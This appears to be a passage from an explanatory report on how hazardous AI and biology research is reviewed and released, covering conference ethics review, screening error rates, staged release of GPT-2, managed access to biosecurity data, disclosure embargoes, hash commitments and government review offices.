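Shevlane argues that conference ethics review changes what researchers write about risk much more than what they release. Authors want their papers accepted, so they avoid saying anything a reviewer might dispute. One academic told him that colleagues filled their impact statements with safe subjects such as climate change. Others suspected that company lawyers and publicity staff checked the statements of industry researchers, who had reason to fear headlines quoting their admissions.

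At ICLR in 2022, one team wrote that their work was relevant to building AGI, which might escape human control. A reviewer complained that the statement lacked nuance and asked them to address the implications of their particular paper. The team deleted the concern and wrote that they foresaw no negative social impact. At NeurIPS in 2021, another team submitted a method for steering the text that language models write. An ethics reviewer objected that they had not acknowledged how hard it is to reduce the risks of such systems. The team copied the reviewer's warning into the paper almost word for word, and NeurIPS accepted the paper with the method unchanged.

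Rejection is too severe for organizers to use often. If they rejected every paper that made AI considerably more capable, they would lose many of the best ones. OpenAI delayed its paper on the language model GPT-3 partly because it feared speeding up the field, yet NeurIPS gave the paper a Best Paper award in 2020. Most submissions also describe general methods with no single use, so neither authors nor reviewers can trace a particular harm to them. Once a paper is out, its authors can't see or control what others build with it.

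Shevlane closely read the reviews of only 14 papers and finished in 2022, but his description still fits the rules in force four years later. His point about general methods, such as a better training algorithm whose effect on democracy nobody can predict, applies less to the content that hazard screening is meant to catch. A specialist can tell whether a page contains a working attack on a named program, so conferences could screen for such content if reviewers with the relevant expertise read the papers.

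### Separate review for risk

Partnership on AI recommended in 2021 that conferences split the review of possible harms between ordinary reviewers and a separate panel of experts from several fields. Reviewers would judge how well authors had engaged with possible harms, as they judge whether authors know the earlier literature. They would expect a long discussion from a paper claiming a breakthrough and a sentence or two, with a citation, from one reporting a small improvement. The panel would then decide whether a risky paper should appear as written. It would first look for a way to publish the paper in some form, by redacting part of it, releasing it in stages, or giving the code only to vetted people.

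The panel should not base its decision only on the dangers that authors disclose, because authors would then learn to hide the worst ones. Partnership on AI also notes that a good discussion of misuse can give attackers ideas. It proposes requiring the discussion for review but redacting parts of it before publication. Conferences would need many more specialists for all this. Partnership on AI suggests a shared database of them, but acknowledges that peer review is already short of people.

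The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) proposes a formula for scoring a paper's risks. Organizers would list possible risks and weight each by how bad its consequences could be. Each reviewer would score the relevant risks from 0 to 5 for likelihood, multiply each score by its weight and add up the results. The conference would then average the reviewers' totals. If the average exceeded a fixed number, the conference could reject the paper, send it to outside experts or publish it under stricter terms.

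An invented example shows what a fixed threshold would get wrong. Suppose the threshold is 45 and reviewers score two papers as follows.

| Risk | Weight | Score, face-recognition dataset | Score, pathogen-design method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Loss of privacy | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Discrimination | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Disinformation | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| **Weighted total** | | **46** | **40** |

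The dataset goes to the experts and the pathogen method doesn't, because several moderate risks add up to more than one grave one. Averaging the reviewers' totals makes this worse. If a virologist gives the pathogen paper a 5 for weapons and two computer scientists each give it a 1, their totals are 50, 10 and 10, and the average falls to about 23, even though only the virologist understood the danger. A heavier weight for weapons would help, but it would also send more harmless biology papers to the experts. It would be safer to refer a paper whenever any one reviewer gives a high score for a catastrophic risk, and use totals for the rest.

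The scores also measure how likely a harm is, not how much the paper adds to what an attacker can already do, so a paper that only repeats a well-known attack could score 5. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute acknowledges that its method could wrongly rate a paper as low risk, and advises publishers to track false alarms and adjust. Hazardous papers that were rated low risk would be much harder to track, because nobody looks again at a paper that passed.

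The institute also wants publishers to keep a public list of rejected papers with the reasons, to expose any prejudice against particular groups of authors. This would be useful for most ethical disputes, but an attacker could use the entries for weapons papers to choose which authors to approach or whose computers to break into. It would be better to show those entries only to an independent auditor.

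### Automated screening and the base-rate problem

Since volunteers miss papers and specialists are scarce, organizers might have software read every submission first. The crudest version, a keyword search, finds papers that mention surveillance, but Shevlane points out that much computer vision research is useful for surveillance without using the word. A language model can judge both what a method does and how its authors describe it.

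*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes a NeurIPS trial of a language model that examined authors' checklist answers and suggested improvements. The organizers let only authors use it so that it could not bias reviewers. Because the assistant was built to improve papers rather than find dangerous ones, the trial gives no error rate for hazard screening. The automated scoring in Li and colleagues' *SciHazard* is closer to hazard screening, but they applied it to answers to hazardous questions rather than to papers. Measuring how often such a system would raise false alarms at a conference would require running it on thousands of ordinary papers.

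Because hazardous papers are probably rare, even a low false alarm rate can mean that most flagged papers are harmless. Suppose a conference receives 10,000 papers, of which 10 are hazardous. If a screen catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990, or about 100 papers, the organizers get about 109 flags, of which about one in twelve is correct.

| Harmless papers wrongly flagged | Total flags | Share of flags that are right |
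|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 19 | about 1 in 2 |
| 1% | about 109 | about 1 in 12 |
| 5% | about 509 | about 1 in 57 |

A flag from this screen is therefore a reason for a person to read the paper, but a poor reason to reject it. If specialists then confirm 90% of the hazardous papers and wrongly confirm 10% of the harmless ones, about 18 papers remain, and nearly half of them are hazardous. The second stage also misses some hazardous papers, so the two stages together miss about two of the ten instead of one. Raters in *SciHazard* spent an hour and a half on each answer. At that rate, reading 109 flagged papers would take about 160 hours, which a large conference could manage, but reading 509 would take more than 760 hours.

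Overall accuracy is a misleading way to compare such tools. Software that never flagged anything would classify 99.9% of these papers correctly and catch none of the hazardous ones. Organizers need separate figures for the share of hazardous papers a tool misses and the share of harmless ones it flags, and the miss rate is hard to measure with so few real cases. In a test on ten hazardous papers, a screen that catches only 70% in the long run would still catch at least nine about one time in seven. Testers could write artificial hazardous papers to get a larger sample, but that would create the kind of material the screen is meant to stop.

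### Journals and preprint servers

Life-science journals have a longer tradition of screening for misuse. In 2003 a group of editors and scientists, including the editors of *Science* and *Nature*, agreed that if an editor concludes that a paper's potential harm outweighs its benefit to society, the paper should be modified or not published. Journals in the *Nature* family use a form to ask life scientists whether their work could threaten public health, national security, crops or livestock. They also ask about particular kinds of experiment, such as making a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen more transmissible. These questions are much more specific than a request to consider negative effects on society, and an editor can send a worrying answer to a biosecurity specialist.

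Editors can also take time to negotiate over individual sentences, as they did with Urbina and Ekins's paper on toxic molecules. Even so, specialists may change their minds, as a US advisory board did after first recommending that the H5N1 bird flu papers be redacted.

Preprint servers post papers before peer review, usually within days of submission. bioRxiv, the main server for biology, screens submissions for plagiarism, unscientific content and material that might pose a health or biosecurity risk. On arXiv, where most AI researchers post, volunteer moderators mainly check that a submission is a genuine scholarly contribution and belongs in its chosen subject. A well-written paper containing a dangerous method could easily pass this check. Work that combines AI and biology often fits either server, so a team that bioRxiv turns away could try arXiv.

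AI researchers often post a preprint around the time they submit to a conference, and conferences generally allow it. NeurIPS provides a preprint version of its template. Its ethics review can't begin until technical reviewers have read and flagged papers. In 2026, ethics review began on July 6, and emergency reviews continued until August 13. If the protein paper had been posted as a preprint on June 1, anyone could have read it for five weeks before ethics review began, and for more than ten weeks before the last emergency review was due. Rejection would deny the researchers a conference publication but would not remove the method from the internet. Even if they withdrew the preprint, arXiv would normally keep the earlier version available.

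An outside check before publication would therefore have to happen at the preprint server. arXiv receives more than 20,000 submissions a month, most of them outside AI. A screen that wrongly flagged 1% of them would delay about seven harmless papers a day, and someone with the right expertise would have to clear each one quickly. Authors who disliked the wait could post the paper on their own website instead, without moderation.

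## Releasing part of a result

Authors who want neither full publication nor silence have four main methods besides redaction, and they often combine them.

| Method | What the author withholds, and from whom | For how long | Who decides | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The more capable versions, from everyone but chosen partners | Weeks to months | The developer | Others rebuild the withheld version, or someone leaks it |
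| Managed access | Data, code or methods, from anyone who hasn't passed a check | Indefinitely, unless the keeper lifts the restriction | The keeper, often with an expert committee | An approved user leaks the material, or the checks shut out honest applicants |
| Coordinated disclosure | Details of a weakness, from everyone but those who can fix it | Until a repair or a deadline | The finder, in contact with the maintainer | The repair comes late, or people who need the warning don't get it |
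| Cryptographic commitment | The whole text, from everyone | Until the author reveals it | The author | The author never reveals it, or it turns out to be worthless |

### Staged release: GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs, which was impressive for a language model in early 2019. OpenAI built it in four sizes. In February it released the smallest and withheld the other three, along with the training data and training code. It feared people would use the larger models to write fake news, impersonate others by email or flood social media with abuse.

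In its announcement, OpenAI (2019) called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some other groups could build the same model, but it hoped to keep their number small at first and give researchers time to discuss the consequences. Some researchers thought the decision was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

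| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility of the model's text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from a survey by Cornell University, one of four research partners that studied GPT-2 for OpenAI. The others were the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. Partners signed a non-commercial agreement to get the withheld models, used them through a secure interface, or both. OpenAI had to negotiate the terms at length with each partner.

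Meanwhile OpenAI watched for misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) divides potential attackers into amateurs, people with moderate programming skills, and well-funded groups such as state agencies. Solaiman and colleagues monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organizing hate movements. People there discussed misusing GPT-2 but showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The researchers attributed the discussion to press coverage of the first release. If they were right, announcing that the model was too dangerous to release had created an attention hazard. They found nobody writing code for an attack, but they could not see what states or sophisticated criminals were doing.

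The partners' results were not especially reassuring. In one Cornell test, 72% of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although some of the GPT-2 samples were hand-picked. The Middlebury researchers showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate for everyday use.

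OpenAI released the full model anyway, on November 5. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and noted that the last increase in size had raised the credibility of the model's output by only 0.19 points, compared with 0.65 for the previous increase. It also accepted that a determined group could build such a model without its help. Some of the earlier alarm had turned to mockery, judging by the title of The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

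By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich and later the head of Conjecture, planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking with other researchers. Gokaslan and Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published theirs that same month, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. They and their colleagues argued in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to replicate, which they had just shown it wasn't. Gokaslan also told Shevlane and Dafoe that security researchers often delay publishing a software flaw by only about a month.

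The digital rights group EFF objected to OpenAI calling its policy an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. It feared that large private labs would come to consider it acceptable to withhold research, and asked OpenAI to at least give academics the full model. The comparison with security was also weak because nobody could fix the public's tendency to believe fluent text the way a developer patches software.

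Solaiman and colleagues concluded that staged release would mainly hinder attackers of low and moderate skill. It is impossible to say whether it prevented any harm, because GPT-2 may have been too weak to be useful, which would also explain the lack of visible misuse. The stages clearly did let OpenAI measure how people reacted to one size before releasing the next, but this helps only if the smaller version is a good guide to the larger one.

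A developer also has to keep the later stages secret. In 2022 Stability AI first let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on hosted computers, and planned to release the model's files later. Someone leaked the files after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Sharing with more partners makes a leak more likely, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged. They proposed vetting researchers once for access to several models, which would reduce negotiation. They also proposed better communication among labs, because OpenAI had mostly been unable to find out how far other groups had got in copying its model.

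### Managed access: the DNA screening paper

Companies that make DNA to order use software to catch requests for dangerous sequences. In 2023, Microsoft researchers preparing for a workshop found that AI protein design tools could produce altered versions of hazardous proteins that the software did not reliably catch. At the workshop, Greg McKelvey Jr., then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, told them they probably shouldn't distribute their paper, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper.

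The researchers took the advice and worked confidentially for ten months with DNA companies and biosecurity organizations to repair the software, going public only after most users had installed the repairs. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) described the problem and the repair in *Science* about two years after the discovery. The repaired software still missed a small fraction of the altered proteins, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*.

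Because of that gap, the data remained hazardous after the repair. Other scientists would need the data to check the paper, but an attacker could use it to look for what the software still missed. The researchers consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organizations and policy experts. Some wanted everything published so that scientists could reproduce the work, while others urged restraint.

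Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-author of the paper, describes the compromise in the company's *When AI Meets Biology*. The researchers sorted their data and code into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, holds the material. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality.

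IBBIS can lift restrictions when the danger has passed, and another trusted organization would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft's team gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the program permanently. Horvitz believes *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse such an arrangement.

Managed access could have let a qualified skeptic examine the toxic molecules that Ekins and Urbina withheld. But readers without approval still have to trust those who have it, and a confidentiality agreement may keep a critic from fully explaining what is wrong with a paper.

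The same group used the system again for *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), leaving the supplementary data with IBBIS. The paper reported in July 2026 that the repaired software held up against widely used design tools in a harder test, though better design tools could defeat it. The group also lists IBBIS among its own institutions, so the organization that decides who may check the data helped produce the study. Nothing suggests that IBBIS has turned away critics, but it could reassure outsiders by publishing how many applications it approves and refuses.

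*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes checks for people who want to use AI tools in biology. The holder of a sensitive paper could use similar checks to screen people who request it. The framework sorts tools into four levels of risk. Anyone may use a level 1 tool. For level 2, the provider confirms an email address or telephone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution. Level 3 adds a stronger identity check, such as a video call or government-issued identification, and evidence that the applicant belongs to the scientific community, such as publications. At level 4, the provider also examines the applicant's project by reading grant documents, confirming that the applicant's institution supports the work, or calling a colleague who knows the plans.

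These checks favor people at rich, established institutions. A capable scientist at a new laboratory in a poor country may have few publications and no well-known employer. NTI's interviewees asked for flexible criteria, and one wanted a person rather than software to make the decision. Some scientists may not want to identify themselves because they fear losing funding over their research interests. A platform run by the US government might also deter researchers in other countries.

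Funding is another weakness. A university group with high staff turnover could struggle to maintain even level 2, and the higher levels need people who can assess a research plan. Few researchers with a sensitive paper could afford an endowment like Microsoft's, so most would need a journal, funder or nonprofit to run the checks for them.

### Coordinated disclosure: embargoes and deadlines

While Wittmann and colleagues were repairing the screening software, they followed the computer security custom of an embargo, during which neither the finder of a flaw nor the software's maintainers publish the details. The finder's deadline pressures slow maintainers, but publishing at the deadline can expose users if the repair isn't ready.

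AI has strained this custom by finding flaws much faster than people can fix them. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects, according to its disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them and, as far as Anthropic knew, repaired 629, or about one in eight of those reported. That share will probably rise, because some of the flaws had been reported only days earlier. Many other possible flaws had not been reported, because people have to check them first. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of about 38,000 candidates and confirmed 94% of the reviewed ones as real.

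Anthropic's deadline for publishing details of a flaw is 135 days after it reports the flaw (90 days plus 45). That may be enough time for a company with a security team, but a volunteer who maintains a small program and receives 30 reports in a week could run out of time through no fault of their own.

The danger continues after a maintainer releases a patch, because an attacker can study the patch to learn what was wrong. This used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that the model can do it much faster and without help. Users therefore have less time to install a patch once it is public, which is an argument for withholding the full technical account a little longer.

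An embargo can also keep a warning from people who need it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave about 50 companies and organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for software flaws. The participants signed confidentiality agreements that kept them from sharing what they found, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos*. If a bank in the program had found a flaw in software that hospitals also use, such terms could have stopped it from warning the hospitals.

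Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, complained to Anthropic that no contract should prevent an organization from warning others about urgent risks. Anthropic loosened the terms in May so that participants could share key information outside the program. A spokesperson said that the partners had asked for confidentiality at the start and that the agreements had changed as the program matured. That is plausible, since few companies want others discussing flaws in their systems, but it is no reason to stop a company from warning others about flaws in software they share. An agreement could keep each company's own flaws confidential and still let participants send urgent warnings to maintainers, government security offices and other users.

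### Cryptographic commitments

During an embargo, readers have to take the finder's word that the flaws exist. When Carlini and colleagues described Mythos Preview in a post in April 2026, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired, so they could discuss few of them. They conceded that this made some of their claims hard to verify. For several of the withheld findings, they published a hash, a short string of characters that a public formula computes from a file. They used a version of SHA-3, which turns a file of any length into 56 characters.

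A researcher can keep a report secret and publish only its hash. When the researcher releases the report months later, anyone can compute its hash and compare the two. If they match, the researcher must have had exactly that report when the first hash came out, since changing a single comma would produce a completely different string. No one knows a practical way to recover a text from its SHA-3 hash, or to write a second text with the same hash. Robert Hooke's anagram served the same purpose less securely, because the same letters can often spell more than one sentence.

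A short text needs more protection than a hash alone. If a company published the hash of a whole-number test score from 0 to 100, a reader could hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matched. Authors can prevent this by adding a long random string to the text before hashing it, and keeping the string secret until they reveal the text.

Anthropic now keeps a public ledger of these commitments, which had 7,349 entries on November 2. An entry shows only the hash and a date until Anthropic reports the flaw to the maintainer. Anthropic then adds the date of discovery and its estimate of the flaw's severity. It names the program and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends.

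Anthropic takes the dates in the ledger from its own records and notes that they can be earlier than the day it computed or posted the hash. To confirm when Anthropic had a file, a reader needs a copy of the hash that someone else saved at the time, for example in a web archive.

Readers can learn almost nothing from a hash until the author reveals the text. Carlini and colleagues write that the files behind their hashes "could be empty." A matching hash can't show that a finding is correct, and an author who has posted a hash can still decide not to publish the finding. Users of a flawed program are also no safer, because a hash doesn't warn them of the flaw.

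An author could use hashes to mislead. For example, someone could write ten reports, each claiming a serious flaw in a different program, and publish a hash of each. If one of the programs later turns out to have such a flaw, the author can reveal that report and keep quiet about the others. Anthropic's ledger offers some protection because withdrawn commitments stay on the list with their hashes and dates, and readers can count them.

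Companies could use the same method for redacted risk reports by publishing a hash of the full version alongside the public one. A court or regulator that later obtained the full text could use the hash to check that the company had not changed it since publication. An outside reader such as METR would still have to judge whether the cuts were fair.

### Which method suits which hazard

Delaying the details makes sense if the danger shrinks in the meantime. In a hypothetical case, a flaw affects 10,000 servers, and each week the owners repair a tenth of those still exposed. About 3,500 are left after ten weeks and about 1,200 after twenty, so an attacker who reads the details by then has far fewer targets. If the details describe how to make a pathogen that no vaccine or treatment can stop, as many people are at risk after twenty weeks as on the first day, so the delay only postpones the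 harm.

| Hazard | What waiting achieves | Suitable release |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaw with an active maintainer | Users install a repair | Embargo with a deadline; a hash in the meantime |
| Flaw in equipment or software that nobody updates | Owners may replace it, slowly | A general warning at once; details much later or never |
| Attack on an encryption method | Users move to another method, often over years | Early notice to standards bodies; a delay that depends on how easily others could find the attack |
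| Biological method with no countermeasure | Little or nothing | Managed access for those who need it, or no release |
| General-purpose model with uncertain uses | The developer learns how people use the smaller versions | Staged release |

A fixed deadline like Anthropic's would not suit the third row, which includes the attack on lattice encryption that AI found in 2026, because no vendor can replace a widely used encryption method in 135 days. Any deadline is a mistake for the fourth row unless researchers have good reason to expect a countermeasure by then. A hash could still protect their claim to the discovery, provided they never promised to reveal the text.

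One paper can contain several kinds of hazard. Wittmann and colleagues delayed the news of a weakness that software companies could repair, and they put the data that would stay dangerous after the repair under managed access. They would eventually have published that data if they had used only a delay, and they might have announced the weakness before the DNA companies were ready if they had used only managed access.

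Staged release depends on being able to learn from early misuse without too much harm. With GPT-2, the first sign of trouble might have been a wave of spam, and OpenAI could have stopped before releasing the larger models. Staged release is less suitable for pathogen research, because the first sign of misuse might be an outbreak.

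## Government reviewers and points of contact

All four methods work better if the author can ask someone who knows what attackers already have, and for some subjects only a government knows. In the invented case, the company took its virology paragraph to a government point of contact. A real company would first have to work out which office to contact, so the table lists the offices whose work best fits each kind of finding.

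| Finding | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired software flaw | The maintainer, then the cyber defense agency CISA | The maintainer, then the National Cyber Security Centre | The maintainer, then a national cybersecurity agency |
| Attack on encryption | National Security Agency and CAISI | National Cyber Security Centre | A national cybersecurity agency |
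| Nuclear weapons information | National Nuclear Security Administration | Ministry of Defence | A national government |
| Biological or chemical method | CAISI, if the company has an agreement | AI Security Institute, if the company has an agreement | No obvious office |

A company has to infer most of these entries from what the offices do. None of the offices appears to have published a procedure for developers to submit a draft paper or system card and get an answer by a known date. In the cases described earlier, researchers found their reviewers through personal contact: Ekins and Urbina through a conference invitation, and Microsoft's protein researchers at a workshop.

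### CAISI

In June 2025, the US Department of Commerce renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and described it as industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. A company that already works with CAISI would therefore naturally contact it first. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with it in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards. In late June, Meta was the only major US developer without an agreement, and it told Reuters that it hoped to sign soon (Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*, which relays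 a *New York Times* report).

The agreements cover access to models. CAISI's testers could probably judge a passage on hacking, since they test for that themselves, but they would have to take a nuclear passage to another agency. CAISI's staff can advise a company to cut a paragraph but can't order it to, because CAISI is not a regulator.

Outsiders can learn less about CAISI's work than they once could. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department announced the three new agreements on May 5, 2026, and removed the details from its website within a week. The department gave no reason. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, writes that in June the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Those assessments would have helped other developers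 see what government testers consider dangerous and how they write about it safely.

### The National Security Agency

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's most sensitive systems, so it has the most relevant expertise on encryption. In private conversations that began in the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The administration asked them to pause the work. This is the clearest recent example of AI developers bringing a dangerous finding to the government before telling the public, and there was no published procedure for doing so.

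VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack-test the best models and handle an encryption emergency. He reports that it examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He doesn't name the models or his sources, so these reports are hard to check. In August the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, had said only that it was in talks to get "access to all the models" and would not confirm that any developer had given it an unreleased one, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026).

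Before reporting a new way to break a code to the NSA, a company should consider that the agency's job includes breaking codes. For software flaws, the US government has had a public charter since 2017 under which officials from several agencies decide whether to tell the maintainer or keep a flaw for intelligence use. A mathematical attack on encryption fits this process less well, because there may be no single maintainer to tell. The company could ask for written terms on how the NSA may use the finding, but it would have little means of enforcing them.

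### Why nuclear content is special

A company can hire a virologist to check a virology passage, but hiring a physicist to check a nuclear passage doesn't work as well. Physicists who know which facts are classified usually aren't allowed to say, so a physicist who is free to advise the company usually doesn't know. Some nuclear weapons information is also "born secret", meaning it is classified as soon as it exists. A company could therefore publish a secret without knowing it, either by combining published physics or by printing something its model worked out.

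Officials can reveal sensitive information through the edits they request. If a company sends them a ten-sentence passage and they ask it to delete the seventh sentence, they have confirmed that the sentence is correct and important. The company could narrow the secret down further by sending several versions of the passage and comparing the replies. Officials can avoid this by asking the company to delete the whole passage, which removes harmless material too, or by declining to comment, which tells the company nothing.

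The agency with the relevant nuclear knowledge is the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the US nuclear stockpile. It began working with Anthropic in April 2024 to test whether Claude models could reveal sensitive nuclear information. Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, said the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated" for such tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

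### A list that a company could use

After a year of testing, NNSA staff wrote a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about building nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic, which used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless.

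NNSA couldn't show Anthropic its classified material, and Anthropic didn't want to show NNSA its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts. They used more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, NNSA checked the labels, and they repeated the cycle to make the classifier more precise.

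In this preliminary test the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Its only errors were missed harmful prompts. These made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of the whole set, so about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations would still have about a one in five chance of flagging none of them.

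Almost all real conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless, so small error rates matter more there, as they do when software screens conference papers. When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who didn't know it was running. That is encouraging, but those prompts were deliberately alarming, which a careful attacker would avoid.

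Two outside experts expressed doubts about the project to Wired in October 2025. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued that a model that never saw nuclear secrets in training has none to reveal, so a test in which it reveals nothing doesn't show that the testers asked the right questions. She called the project security theater and questioned whether largely unregulated companies should get such sensitive information. Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists was less critical, but wanted Anthropic to explain in more detail which risk it was worried about, because the classified nature of the work made it hard for outsiders to judge how much the classifier had achieved. Anthropic replied that it builds such safeguards in advance for risks that future models may pose.

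Khlaaf's first objection has weakened since then. In 2026 models found new mathematical results in cryptography that weren't in any training data, so it is less safe to assume that a model knows only the secrets people have given it. But weapons design also depends on experimental data that a model can't derive, so the objection still partly holds. Stephenson's complaint stands because the list is still private. Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that governments have not agreed how much risk from AI is tolerable, and that the public should have a part in deciding. The NNSA list in effect sets such a limit for one subject, and a government agency and a company agreed on it between themselves.

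The classifier screens conversations, but document reviewers could use the same method. An agency that can't say which facts are secret might still give companies a list of warning signs, such as a passage that moves from how a reactor works to how to shape a component. A reviewer who found one would know to take the draft to NNSA. The list would catch only passages that resemble known dangers, and companies would have to guard it because the signs hint at which information is sensitive. Anthropic has offered its approach to other AI developers, so a shared list is conceivable.

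### The British and European offices

Britain divides the work between two bodies. One is the AI Security Institute, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which tests models for dangerous abilities, including help with hacking and with biological and chemical weapons. Like CAISI, it depends on companies' consent. Microsoft made an agreement with it in May 2026. The institute's specialists could judge a passage from a system card and would often know the material already, since they may have produced the underlying results. But the institute has no legal power to see a draft or hold it back.

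The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. It accepts reports of flaws in the government's online services from people who can't reach the service's owner, and it gives technical advice on encryption. GCHQ also gathers intelligence, so a company has the same reason to be cautious about sharing a new attack as it does in the United States. In 2018 GCHQ published how it decides whether to disclose the flaws it discovers, so a company can at least learn what GCHQ will consider.

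The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has a stronger legal position than any of the others. Developers that follow the EU code of practice send it their full reports on a model's risks, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from them under the AI Act. However, a company may hesitate to ask its regulator for informal advice about a paragraph that reveals a weakness. The office's powers also concern models on the European market, so they do not cover a research paper unconnected to such a model. A new attack on encryption would be a matter for a national agency, such as Germany's BSI or France's ANSSI, because EU countries keep responsibility for their own national security.

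### Executive Order 14409

In 2026 the US government expanded its review of models but not of documents. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It makes the director of the NSA responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of how well they can hack. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom they choose together with officials. The order rules out any mandatory license or clearance for new models. Just Security points out that the president would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress to impose such a requirement lawfully.

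The order does not cover papers, system cards or risk reports. Its licensing clause mentions "publication", but only of models. The nearest thing to a channel for findings is GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws that a different part of the order required the Treasury to form within 30 days. It is meant to confirm flaws, decide which are most urgent and help distribute patches. It could take the unpatched flaw from the invented system card, but the virology paragraph does not appear to fall within its work.

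The order can still affect what a system card contains. A developer can't publish a model's score on a classified test or describe the tasks, so readers can't use the result as they would a score reported under the STREAM standard. De Mooy suggests that the government could encourage participation by letting companies say that a model completed the review. That statement would look reassuring, but a reader who doesn't know the threshold couldn't tell whether the model had passed comfortably, passed narrowly or only spent 30 days in a government data center.

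The 30 days would suit a review of documents, because a company usually publishes its system card on the day of release and should have a nearly finished draft by then. Officials who had just tested the model could read the draft and object to a sentence while the company could still change it. A company may well share its draft with officials informally, and the order doesn't prevent this.

### The unpublished framework

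Officials worked out the details of the voluntary scheme over the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and the White House said the framework was complete by its August 1 deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4 officials went through it with a group that also included Meta and Nvidia. The administration did not plan to publish it, and uninvited companies could only guess at its contents, as Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what nobody outside the process knew about it, starting with which models it covers.

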